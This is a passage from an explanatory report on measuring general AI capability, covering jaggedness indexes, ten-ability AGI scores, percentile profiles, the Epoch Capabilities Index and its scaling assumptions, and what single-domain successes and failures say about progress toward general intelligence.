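Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the brain, like a computer, is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The same is true of every machine anyone could build, so these limits don't show that people are a worse example of generality than machines.

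*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical reason for starting with people: they are the only existing example of general intelligence. A list of human abilities at least describes a kind of mind known to work across a wide range of situations. With only one example, though, nobody can tell which of those abilities a general intelligence must have and which are accidents of human history.

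Goldfeder and colleagues would rather measure how quickly a system learns new tasks, which fixed tests miss. Their proposed goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is an AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. But someone would still have to choose which tasks the system should learn and decide which tasks are "important", so the dispute over which tasks to include would remain.

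Their objection is most convincing against profiles that stop at the human level, which can't show that Stockfish is better than Carlsen. It is less convincing against using human scores as a unit of measurement, because a scale marked in human units can continue past the best human.

### Reading a clock

A list of impressive skills can miss failures at ordinary tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, contrasts Gemini Deep Think's gold-medal score at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad with results from ClockBench, which tests whether models can read analogue clocks. The best model read them correctly 50.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.1 per cent for people. *Technical Performance*, the web version of the report's chapter on the subject, gives the model's score as 50.6 per cent.

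ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* describes four kinds of question. The model has to say whether a clock shows a valid time and, if so, read it; add or subtract an interval; work out the result of turning one hand through a given angle; and convert the time to other time zones. The paper suggests that models struggle because the task requires reasoning with the picture itself instead of with text.

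Neither extra reasoning nor general strength reliably helps models read analogue clocks. On an early version of the leaderboard, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8 per cent, while GPT-5 High, which thinks for longer, scored only 11.1 per cent. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 High was the best clock reader in the AI Index and Claude Opus 4.6 the worst. Yet Opus 4.6 led ARC-AGI-3 when that benchmark came out, and METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours.

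When the benchmark launched in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 13.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. The top score had risen to about 50 per cent by the following April, so these figures don't show the limit of models released since then, such as GPT-6 Astra.

### The jaggedness index

One test counts questions out of 15 and another reports percentages, so testers need a common scale before they can compare domains. Morris and colleagues measure each result in human standard deviations. The standard deviation describes how widely people's scores are spread around their average, and the converted result is called a z-score:

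z = (model's score − human mean) / human standard deviation

Any z-score above 3 then becomes 3, and any below −3 becomes −3, which stops one extreme result from swamping the rest. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of these limited scores across all the tasks:

J = √( Σ(z − z̄)² / N )

Here z̄ is the model's average z-score and N is the number of tasks. J is zero if the model is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task, and it can't exceed 3.

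Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two tasks. One is the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question contest for strong school students, and the other is ARC-AGI-1, the test of coloured-grid puzzles:

| | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, score out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | 75% |
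| z-score in mathematics | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| z-score in visual reasoning | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores. The newer model did better at both tasks but improved more at the puzzles, so its profile is smoother.

The human averages, however, come from different groups of people. The mathematics figures are for AIME contestants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the puzzle figures are for LeGris and colleagues' online participants. If ordinary adults averaged one correct answer on the AIME, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the same model answers would put both models at the limit of 3 in mathematics. Their indices would each rise by more than a third, to 2.01 and 1.26.

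Both tests are also too easy for the scale. A perfect score corresponds to a z-score of 2.50 on AIME but only 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a model that got everything right on both would still have an index of 0.47 despite showing no weakness on either test.

Two tasks are also too few to show whether a model is becoming less jagged. ClockBench's leaderboard lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 18.9 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro at 28.9 per cent and people at 90.7 per cent. It gives no standard deviation for people, but if the figure is 20 points or less, both models are more than three standard deviations below people and their z-scores are capped at −3. With clocks as a third task, the index rises from 2.05 for the older model to 2.19 for the newer one. Gemini improved on all three tests, yet it now appears to be getting more jagged. The cap causes this reversal, because it keeps the z-score for clocks at −3 while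 the one for mathematics rises.

At the top of the scale, the same limit hides the difference between slightly and vastly superhuman performance. Take chess as an invented third task, and assume that players' ratings average 1,400 with a standard deviation of 400. The table shows three imaginary models that match Gemini 3 Pro in mathematics and visual reasoning but differ at chess:

| Chess rating | z-score | After the limit | J with the limit | J without it |
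|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 (grandmaster) | 3.00 | 3 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 2,900 (slightly above the best human) | 3.75 | 3 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| 3,700 (far above any human) | 5.75 | 3 | 1.06 | 2.19 |

All three have the same index, although Carlsen at his peak would usually beat the first and would almost never win or draw against the third. Morris and colleagues concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a meaningful human level, such as the 99th or 99.9th percentile. That would make the limit easier to explain, but the models rated 2,900 and 3,700 would still get the same score. A tester interested in superhuman ability should also publish the original z-scores.

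It is also hard to say whether an index of 0.91 is large, because individual people are uneven too. If scores on two tasks follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, about 7 per cent of people would be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro, and about 0.3 per cent at least as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Measuring J for each person in the baseline would replace this rough estimate with a measurement.

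A falling index doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safer. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that is very good at coding but has little common sense could cause accidents, while a model with more even abilities might be better at carrying out a complicated plan without human help. They offer these as possibilities for researchers to test, and the index alone can't show which danger is greater.

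### An AGI score from ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which classifies human mental abilities according to which test results tend to go together. Each of ten abilities is worth ten points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
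|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on every row, so no set of weights could reverse their order. The totals are less reliable, because they depend on how the list divides mental abilities into rows. Memory has three rows, so it accounts for 30 of the 100 points. If it had one row, worth the same as each of the others, GPT-5 would score 65. If the list also left out speed, which depends partly on hardware, GPT-5 would score 70, 13 points above its original total. GPT-4 would score about 29 in both cases, almost the same as its original total.

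GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage means it had no appreciable ability to retain what it learned from recent experience. The tests check, for example, whether a system can recall an address someone mentioned earlier in the day or the plot of a film it saw last weekend. GPT-5 could work around this by keeping a very long text in its context window, and it could look up facts with a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue they make a system look more general than it is. Long texts take a lot of computation to process, and the method fails on work that requires weeks of accumulated experience.

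A profile of strengths and weaknesses is a fair way to diagnose a model, but it is less suitable for predicting what a complete system will do, because software can supply some of what the model lacks. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent with a harness, software around the model that preserved its earlier reasoning. This shows that harnesses can make up for part of a model's lack of long-term memory. It doesn't settle whether they can replace long-term memory entirely, because remembering the last few moves of a game is much easier than remembering a month at work.

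The human standard is higher than "a well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 per cent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, and that a college degree alone wouldn't be enough. For example, many history professors would lose the two points for calculus. Scoring also involves judgment, because the definition describes tasks but doesn't set fixed questions. This lets graders use the best tests available and makes it harder to train a model on the answers, but two graders could give the same system different totals.

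Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights for their total score could be reasonable, and that a system with a kind of amnesia could still score 90 per cent. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores.

### Percentiles for ten faculties

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also uses ten categories, but different ones. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these faculties at once.

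Under the framework, AI systems and a representative sample of adults would do the same tasks, which an independent body would check and testers would keep private. For each faculty, the profile shows the percentage of people that the system outperforms. A result such as "better than 70 per cent of adults" is easier to understand than a z-score, and it doesn't assume that human scores follow a bell curve. That assumption can be badly wrong. On ARC-AGI-1, a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation in Morris and colleagues' example would put about 6 per cent of people above the maximum score of 100 per cent.

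However, percentiles also have a ceiling. Once a system beats everyone in the sample, its percentile can't rise any further, so a narrow win and an overwhelming one get the same score.

A percentile profile can also set a stricter standard than it appears to. One of the framework's examples is a hypothetical system that beats the median person in all ten faculties, which few people could do. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, one in 11 would be. People who are below average at something can still have general intelligence, so a system that fails this test isn't necessarily less general than a typical person.

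The two designs also treat tools differently. DeepMind's framework tests the whole system, including any built-in tools, and measures what it can accomplish regardless of how. A model with a built-in notebook might therefore do well on memory under this framework but get little or no credit from Hendrycks and colleagues. DeepMind acknowledges a drawback: a model's apparent intelligence depends on the software around it, as if picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent.

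So far the framework is a plan for measurement. Its published charts show imaginary systems, and it identifies large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. The AGI score has been applied to real models, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website, both out of date by then.

Newer models have been tested on many separate benchmarks, but the results don't form a profile. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems but drove around a car park at less than walking pace. These abilities are clearly uneven by human standards, but measuring how uneven would require giving both tests to the same group of people, and hardly anyone in a representative sample would solve a single FrontierMath problem.

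### How two systems can change places

Even testers who agree on the domains and the human sample can disagree about which system is ahead. Here are invented percentiles for two systems in five domains, with four ways of summarising them:

| Domain or summary | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99 | 70 |
| Programming | 98 | 68 |
| Writing | 90 | 66 |
| Memory | 75 | 65 |
| Visual reasoning | 8 | 61 |
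| **Mean** | **74** | **66** |
| **Minimum** | **8** | **61** |
| **Domains at the 50th percentile or higher** | **4 of 5** | **5 of 5** |
| **Domains at the 90th percentile or higher** | **3 of 5** | **0 of 5** |

System A has a higher mean score than System B but a lower minimum. System B outperforms the median person in more domains, while System A outperforms a person at the 90th percentile in more domains.

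The best summary depends on how people will use the system. Someone who can choose a different system for each job can compare scores in each domain and use A for mathematics. If a job needs all five abilities, the weakest one may determine whether the system can do it, so B is the safer choice. The count comes closest to measuring breadth as a share of domains, but it doesn't show how far a score is from the line, so a system at the 49th percentile counts the same as one at the 1st.

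Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise between the mean and the minimum. He objects that an ordinary average lets strengths compensate for serious weaknesses, and replaces it with a family of averages:

Mₚ = ( Σ sᵖ / n )^(1/p)

Here s is the score in each domain and n is the number of domains. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. Lower values of p give the weakest scores more influence. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches zero, equals the harmonic mean when p is −1, and approaches the lowest score as p goes to negative infinity. The geometric mean of the percentiles in the table is 55 for System A and 66 for System B, so even this moderate penalty for unevenness puts B ahead.

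The method makes GPT-5 look much weaker when applied to Hendrycks and colleagues' profiles. Fourati calculates an ordinary mean of 58 per cent for GPT-5, one point above their total, but a geometric mean of 16 per cent and a harmonic mean of zero. His preferred measure, which averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, is 24 per cent for GPT-5 and 7 per cent for GPT-4.

GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 per cent is mostly an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so he replaces each zero with one millionth. If he had used 1 per cent instead, the geometric mean would have been 39 per cent, even though the difference between the two replacements is far too small for any test of memory to detect. His preferred measure has the same problem, because it includes the geometric mean and other means that are even more sensitive to zeros.

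Fourati also argues that 24 per cent is more realistic because it is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 18 per cent for the Pro version and 10 per cent for another. But the 24 per cent figure and the ARC-AGI-2 scores measure different things, so their closeness is weak evidence. The average participant in ARC Prize's own human tests solved at most about 53 per cent of those puzzles, which doesn't mean that people are only half generally intelligent.

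## Reducing many results to one capability score

A capability index estimates one score per model from its results on many benchmarks. It compares models only with one another, unlike Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score, which measures them against a human standard. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI maintains. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has described it as "a graph that tries to represent all of AI progress".

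### How the index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It is based on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Every model has an ability, C, and every benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model should score 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability, more on an easier one and less on a harder one. This is Elo's formula in different units, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. It also adds a slope, which describes how sharply a benchmark separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty.

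Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML sets unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI is the test of coloured-grid puzzles. The last row applies the same formula to a model at 167, the score of GPT-6 Astra:

| Ability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
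| 167 | 85% | 99% |

An increase in capability score from 140 to 150 adds 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI but only 20 on WeirdML. Ten more points above 167 would add about eight percentage points on WeirdML but only one on ARC-AGI, where results are already close to the maximum.

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They adjusted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. As with Elo ratings, only differences matter, so Epoch fixes the scale by convention. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable.

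### Comparing models that never took the same test

The 1,324 scores fill only about a fifth of the grid of 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so many pairs of models have few tests in common or none. Other models can connect them. Suppose an old model took only an easy test and a new model took only a hard one, and each scored 50 per cent. A third model took both tests, scoring 88 per cent on the easy one and 27 per cent on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the comparison works like this:

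1. The old model's ability equals the easy test's difficulty. Call this 120.
2. A score of 88 per cent puts the third model 20 points above the easy test, at 140.
3. A score of 27 per cent puts it ten points below the hard test, whose difficulty must be 150.
4. The new model scored 50 per cent on the hard test, so its ability is also 150, or 30 points above the old model's.

The formula also predicts that the new model would score 95 per cent on the easy test, which anyone with access to the model could check.

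An error in the third model's results would carry over into the comparison. If that model had seen some of the easy test's questions in training and scored 95 per cent instead of 88, the new model would appear to be 39 points ahead of the old one. In practice the slopes are unknown too, so the method needs many models with scores on several tests each. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent, because scores near either end give little information about ability.

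### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

| Model | Release | ECI | Points a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The scores for GPT-4 and o1 come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and Astra's from its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

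Epoch's analysis of every model that set a record suggests that progress sped up once and then held steady. It found that the pace rose by about 90 per cent in April 2024, from roughly eight points a year to 15, and it estimated the pace at 14 points a year for the two years to September 2026. The last column of the table appears to show steady acceleration, but that depends on which four models are included.

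Small differences between scores mean little. Epoch AI recalculates every score whenever it adds data, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. For example, o1's score was 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one.

### Which abilities count

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, which cover the domains in this report very unevenly:

| Domain | Benchmarks in the index |
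|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8, including two versions each of FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4 |
| Programming | At least 7, including SWE-bench Verified |
| Games | 4: Chess Puzzles, BALROG, Mystery Game Puzzles and EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game |
| Creative writing | 1: Lech Mazur Writing |
| Persuasion | None |

None of the games benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) involves playing chess or Go against an opponent. Epoch leaves out Elo-style results because its formula needs scores between 0 and 100 per cent. The chess engine Stockfish can't get an ECI because a system needs results on at least four of the benchmarks, and Stockfish couldn't attempt that many. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it excels in its own field.

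The fit gives more influence to benchmarks with steeper slopes and less noise, so the number of benchmarks in a domain doesn't determine the domain's weight. If scores on a writing test were unrelated to scores on other benchmarks, the test's slope would be close to zero, and even a very high score would barely raise a model's index. The index therefore treats an unusual strength mostly as noise. That makes sense for estimating what models' abilities have in common, but it hides the unevenness that a capability profile is meant to show.

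Epoch also uses each model's best score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort, and many of the scores come from outside leaderboards with their own harnesses. An ECI score therefore reflects a model's best results, which may come from different test conditions than other models' results.

Another approach is to choose the weights openly. The company Artificial Analysis publishes indexes for particular professions, such as law and healthcare. According to Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*, their weights depend on how often each capability appears in real tasks in that field. Readers can inspect such weights and disagree with them, but the scores still depend on the list of tests. In September 2026 the company published three versions of its main Intelligence Index in about a week, as TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* describes:

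| Version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2, with new tests and without GPQA Diamond, a saturated science test | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3, with two tests of computer work added | 53 | 53 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) then announced that the two models were tied. Neither model had changed during the week, but both lost points because the tests got harder. Item response theory largely avoids this problem by estimating the difficulty of the tests separately from the ability of the models. But a model can still move up the ranking when tests that suit it are added.

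### Is there one ability behind the scores?

A single score is a fair summary if models that do well on one test usually do well on the others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reports that one component, a weighted combination of benchmark scores, accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the variation between about 100 publicly available models. Three components together accounted for about 97 per cent. Ilić and Gignac (2024) likewise found a strong general factor in the results of 591 language models on 12 tests, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Their paper's title leaves open whether this is a sign of artificial general intelligence or only of achievement.

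Psychologists find a similar pattern in people and call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. But a common factor among models doesn't show that one mental ability produces all the scores. In a group of children aged four to 14, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Model size and the amount of training data could have the same effect. Here are invented scores for six models:

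| | Arithmetic | Poetry |
|---|---|---|
| Small models | 20, 25, 30 | 30, 25, 20 |
| Large models | 80, 85, 90 | 90, 85, 80 |

Among models of the same size, those that are better at arithmetic are worse at poetry, with a correlation of −1. Across all six models, the correlation between the two skills is 0.96. A single factor would summarise these scores very well, but it wouldn't help predict how a model's poetry changes when a developer trains it to be better at arithmetic without changing its size. Developers also train their models on similar text and copy one another's methods, and many models are variants of the same original, so a hundred models are much weaker evidence than a hundred unrelated people would be.

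A common factor is also compatible with any amount of jaggedness. If every improvement in chess came with an improvement in writing, the two would be perfectly correlated, even if every model played chess better than any human and wrote worse than most children. Correlations depend on how models compare with each other, so they don't measure breadth, which depends on which human standards a model passes.

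Newer work has found that abilities differ along more than one dimension, even among leading models. Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity, but admit that it can't capture a model's abilities. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula explained 81 per cent of the variation on average. Some of the errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted at repairing code in SWE-bench Verified but worse on GeoBench, a test that includes images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different skills.

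*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single ability with four: abstract puzzle solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. The four-ability version predicted scores left out of the calculation much better than the single-ability version did. This is good evidence that one ability isn't enough, but weaker evidence for these particular four. Only 6 per cent of the possible scores were available, so the method had to estimate four abilities from about six scores for each model or group of people. Without extra assumptions, such as that new models usually improve on their predecessors, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities.

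### Rating the tasks instead

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) starts with the tasks instead of the models' scores. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as attention, logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular field, and had a language model rate about 16,000 questions on each. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time.

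Researchers can then use the ratings to predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly. Suppose a model can usually answer questions rated up to 4 for reasoning but only up to 2 for chemistry knowledge. It will probably solve a logic puzzle rated 3 for reasoning and fail a chemistry question that needs little reasoning but is rated 4 for chemistry knowledge. A prediction based on a single ability score would be the same for both questions if they were equally difficult on average. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reports that the predictions are about 88 per cent accurate for models such as GPT-4o.

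Another advantage of this approach is that the ratings stay the same when better models appear. In the ECI, a benchmark's difficulty depends on the models that have taken it. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had yet done well on them. But someone still has to choose the 18 scales and define their levels, and mistakes by the model that rates the questions will affect every profile.

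### A scale without natural units

Most users of an index also want to know how fast AI is improving, which requires a point to represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Critics object that the formula, not the scores, determines how much progress a point represents. A different formula can fit the same scores equally well.

Suppose we replace ability with a number s that doubles every five ECI points, and replace difficulty with a number t that does the same. The formula becomes

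expected score = 1 / (1 + (t/s)^k)

where k is 5α divided by the natural logarithm of 2. It predicts exactly the same scores as before for every model and benchmark. But if the ECI rises by a steady 14 points a year, s doubles about every four months. One graph shows a straight line and the other an exponential curve.

The two scales also give different relative sizes for the same advances. The ECI rose by 16.5 points from GPT-4 to o1 and by 17 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so the two steps look almost equal. Measured in s, the second step was about 30 times as large as the first, and no benchmark result can show which description is right.

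The new formula has the same form as the one METR uses for time horizons, where s is the horizon and t is the time a person needs to do the task. When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. The straight line on Epoch's graph and the exponential growth on METR's can therefore show much the same progress.

A second objection is that a change in the mix of benchmarks can look like a change in the pace of progress. Suppose models improve every year by 20 points at mathematics and five at understanding images. An index that weights the two subjects equally rises by 12.5 points a year. If most new benchmarks are mathematical and raise the weight of mathematics to 80 per cent, the index rises by 17 points a year. Progress appears to have accelerated by 36 per cent, although neither rate has changed. This could have happened in 2024, when companies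 introduced models trained to reason at length and researchers released many new tests of mathematics and programming, which suited those models.

Epoch says its scale is linear, so ten points should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it, though it concedes that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI. This reply is weak because nobody has measured impressiveness independently of the index. A better defence is that the ECI scale is simpler, because every benchmark's curve on it has the same shape and differs only in position and steepness, whereas the curves on the s scale have different shapes. But real benchmarks needn't follow curves of a single shape.

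Ho and colleagues have a stronger argument against the suspicion that the trend is an illusion. Their calculation didn't use the models' release dates or how much computing power went into them, yet the abilities of the leading models rose in a nearly straight line. The index also agreed well with the logarithm of METR's time horizons (an R² of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). But that comparison depends on taking the logarithm, which is the step the critics dispute. The index now includes METR's horizons among its 59 inputs, so future agreement will be less independent.

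A sudden change of pace can be an artifact of the mix of benchmarks, but not of the units. Smoothly stretching a scale can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't remove a sharp bend at one date. Epoch found the 2024 acceleration in the ECI, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics tests, but not in WeirdML. This fits the idea that models began improving faster at the kinds of reasoning that companies had started to train for. It is weaker evidence that all their abilities began improving faster.

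### Where people fit on the scale

The ECI has no mark for human performance, so a score of 167 doesn't show whether a model is better than people at anything. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tried to add such marks by treating nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as extra test-takers. A single scale failed because tests that are easy for people are often hard for models, and one ranking can't put people both above and below the same model. On GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice science test, skilled people from outside the field scored 22 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Yet people did better than many models on abstract puzzles.

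With four scales, the leading models of August 2026 were above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning. In abstract puzzles they were probably above the average adult but below the other groups, and in long practical tasks they were about level with skilled generalists. The first result reflects recall more than the ability to do science, since even specialists can't remember a whole field. The second may underestimate the models, because the analysis predates GPT-6 Astra and assumes that most people score near-perfectly on ARC-AGI. LeGris and colleagues found much lower averages.

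The conclusions also depend on which solution the calculation reaches. Six of the ten runs gave these results. The other four fitted the scores equally well, but put the leading models below the average adult on abstract puzzles and close to overtaking every human group on long practical tasks.

Epoch's scores for particular domains don't show how models compare with people in those domains. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch adjusts every domain to the same scale, so if all models were far better than people at mathematics and far worse at cybersecurity, the domain scores wouldn't show it.

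A capability index is most useful for ranking models that have taken different tests, provided their margins of error don't overlap much, and for choosing which models to examine more closely. When Hong tested six models on real work from Epoch's own staff, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To count the domains in which a model outperforms people, researchers still need a human baseline in each one.

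## Forecasting general intelligence from uneven performance

Morris and colleagues loosely define general intelligence as an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. People often use results from single domains to argue about when it will arrive. Some conclude that it must be near because AI is superhuman at a particular task, and others that it must be far off because AI gets something simple wrong, but both arguments have failed before.

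### What people expected from chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three of the founders of AI research, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem "to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

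They were reasoning from people, who need memory, concentration and planning to play chess well, and who use the same abilities elsewhere. A computer can reach the same level by another route. *Mastering Games with AI* describes classical game programs as storing explicit knowledge about a game and searching through it efficiently. In chess the search works like this:

1. The program lists every legal move, every reply to each move, every answer to each reply, and so on to a chosen depth.
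2. It scores each final position with a formula, for example by counting nine points for a queen and one for a pawn, with adjustments for such things as the safety of the king.
3. It works backwards from those scores, assuming that each side always picks the move that is best for itself.
4. It plays the move with the best guaranteed result.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes, enough to follow every line for nearly seven moves, counting each side's moves separately. Skipping lines that a sensible opponent would never allow can almost double that depth.

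Search works in chess because the rules are complete and nothing is hidden, so a program can calculate exactly what any move leads to. A doctor choosing a treatment cannot calculate its consequences this way.

An achievement is evidence that general intelligence is near only if the achievement would be less likely were general intelligence far off. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of general intelligence within ten years. If a superhuman chess engine is equally likely to appear whether or not general intelligence is that close, the estimate should stay at 20 per cent when one appears. If the engine is three times as likely to appear when general intelligence is that close, the estimate should rise to 43 per cent. Hofstadter guessed, in effect, that no narrow program could play superhuman chess, but narrow programs went on to do so.

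To infer from a strong result on one task that general intelligence is near, someone would have to show that no narrow method could have produced the result. The best evidence is a result from a system that had no special training for the task and does well at many others. A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad from a general-purpose model is therefore better evidence than a silver-medal score from AlphaProof, which DeepMind built to prove theorems.

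Even a general-purpose model can improve at one task for narrow reasons. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an example in a talk published as Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026). GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5, and many people took this as a sign of general progress, but Karpathy said that OpenAI had added a huge amount of chess data to the training set. He was recalling something he had read online, so the story needs confirmation. Still, forecasters have to rule out this kind of explanation before they treat improvement at one task as evidence of general progress.

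### Simple failures that didn't last

For a long time, the favourite example of a simple failure was that language models couldn't count the letters in "strawberry". Karpathy said in the same talk that he thought developers had patched this, and gave a new example. When he asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, leading models answered that he should walk, which would leave the car at home. He found it baffling that Claude Opus 4.7 could reorganise a 100,000-line program and still give that answer.

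AI models have also improved quickly on harder tests. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, review where AI has caught up with human experts and where people remain ahead. They give ARC-AGI-2 as one example of a more durable human advantage. When the test came out in 2025, people succeeded in 62 per cent of 13,405 attempts and leading models scored under 5 per cent. By the time the review appeared, models had overtaken the average participant. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from below 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent in six months.

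Developers don't bring general intelligence much closer by fixing only one famous failure. A model can learn how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry" without getting better at anything else. A better test would use new questions of the same kind, written after the model's release.

Some weaknesses have also lasted. Margondai and colleagues cite Stanford HAI's finding that robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out more than two years apart, a zero for long-term memory storage.

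An argument based on an AI system's failure is much stronger when a general system would need the missing ability, developers have tried hard to supply it, and several generations of models have made little progress. Long-term memory comes closest to this standard, but the published scores cover only two models, the newer from August 2025. Counting letters never met these conditions, because hardly any useful work depends on it.

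### Why checkable tasks improve fastest

A popular explanation among researchers is that AI models improve fastest at tasks they can practise. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy argues that computers used to automate tasks a programmer could specify, and that AI now automates tasks whose results someone can verify. To practise a task, a model must be able to start again after each attempt and make many attempts efficiently, and a program must be able to score them.

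Training on a mathematics problem might work like this:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to a problem with a known answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with the right one. Suppose four match.
3. The training procedure adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to produce reasoning like that in the four successful solutions, and less likely to produce reasoning like that in the other twelve.
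4. The procedure repeats this with many thousands of problems.

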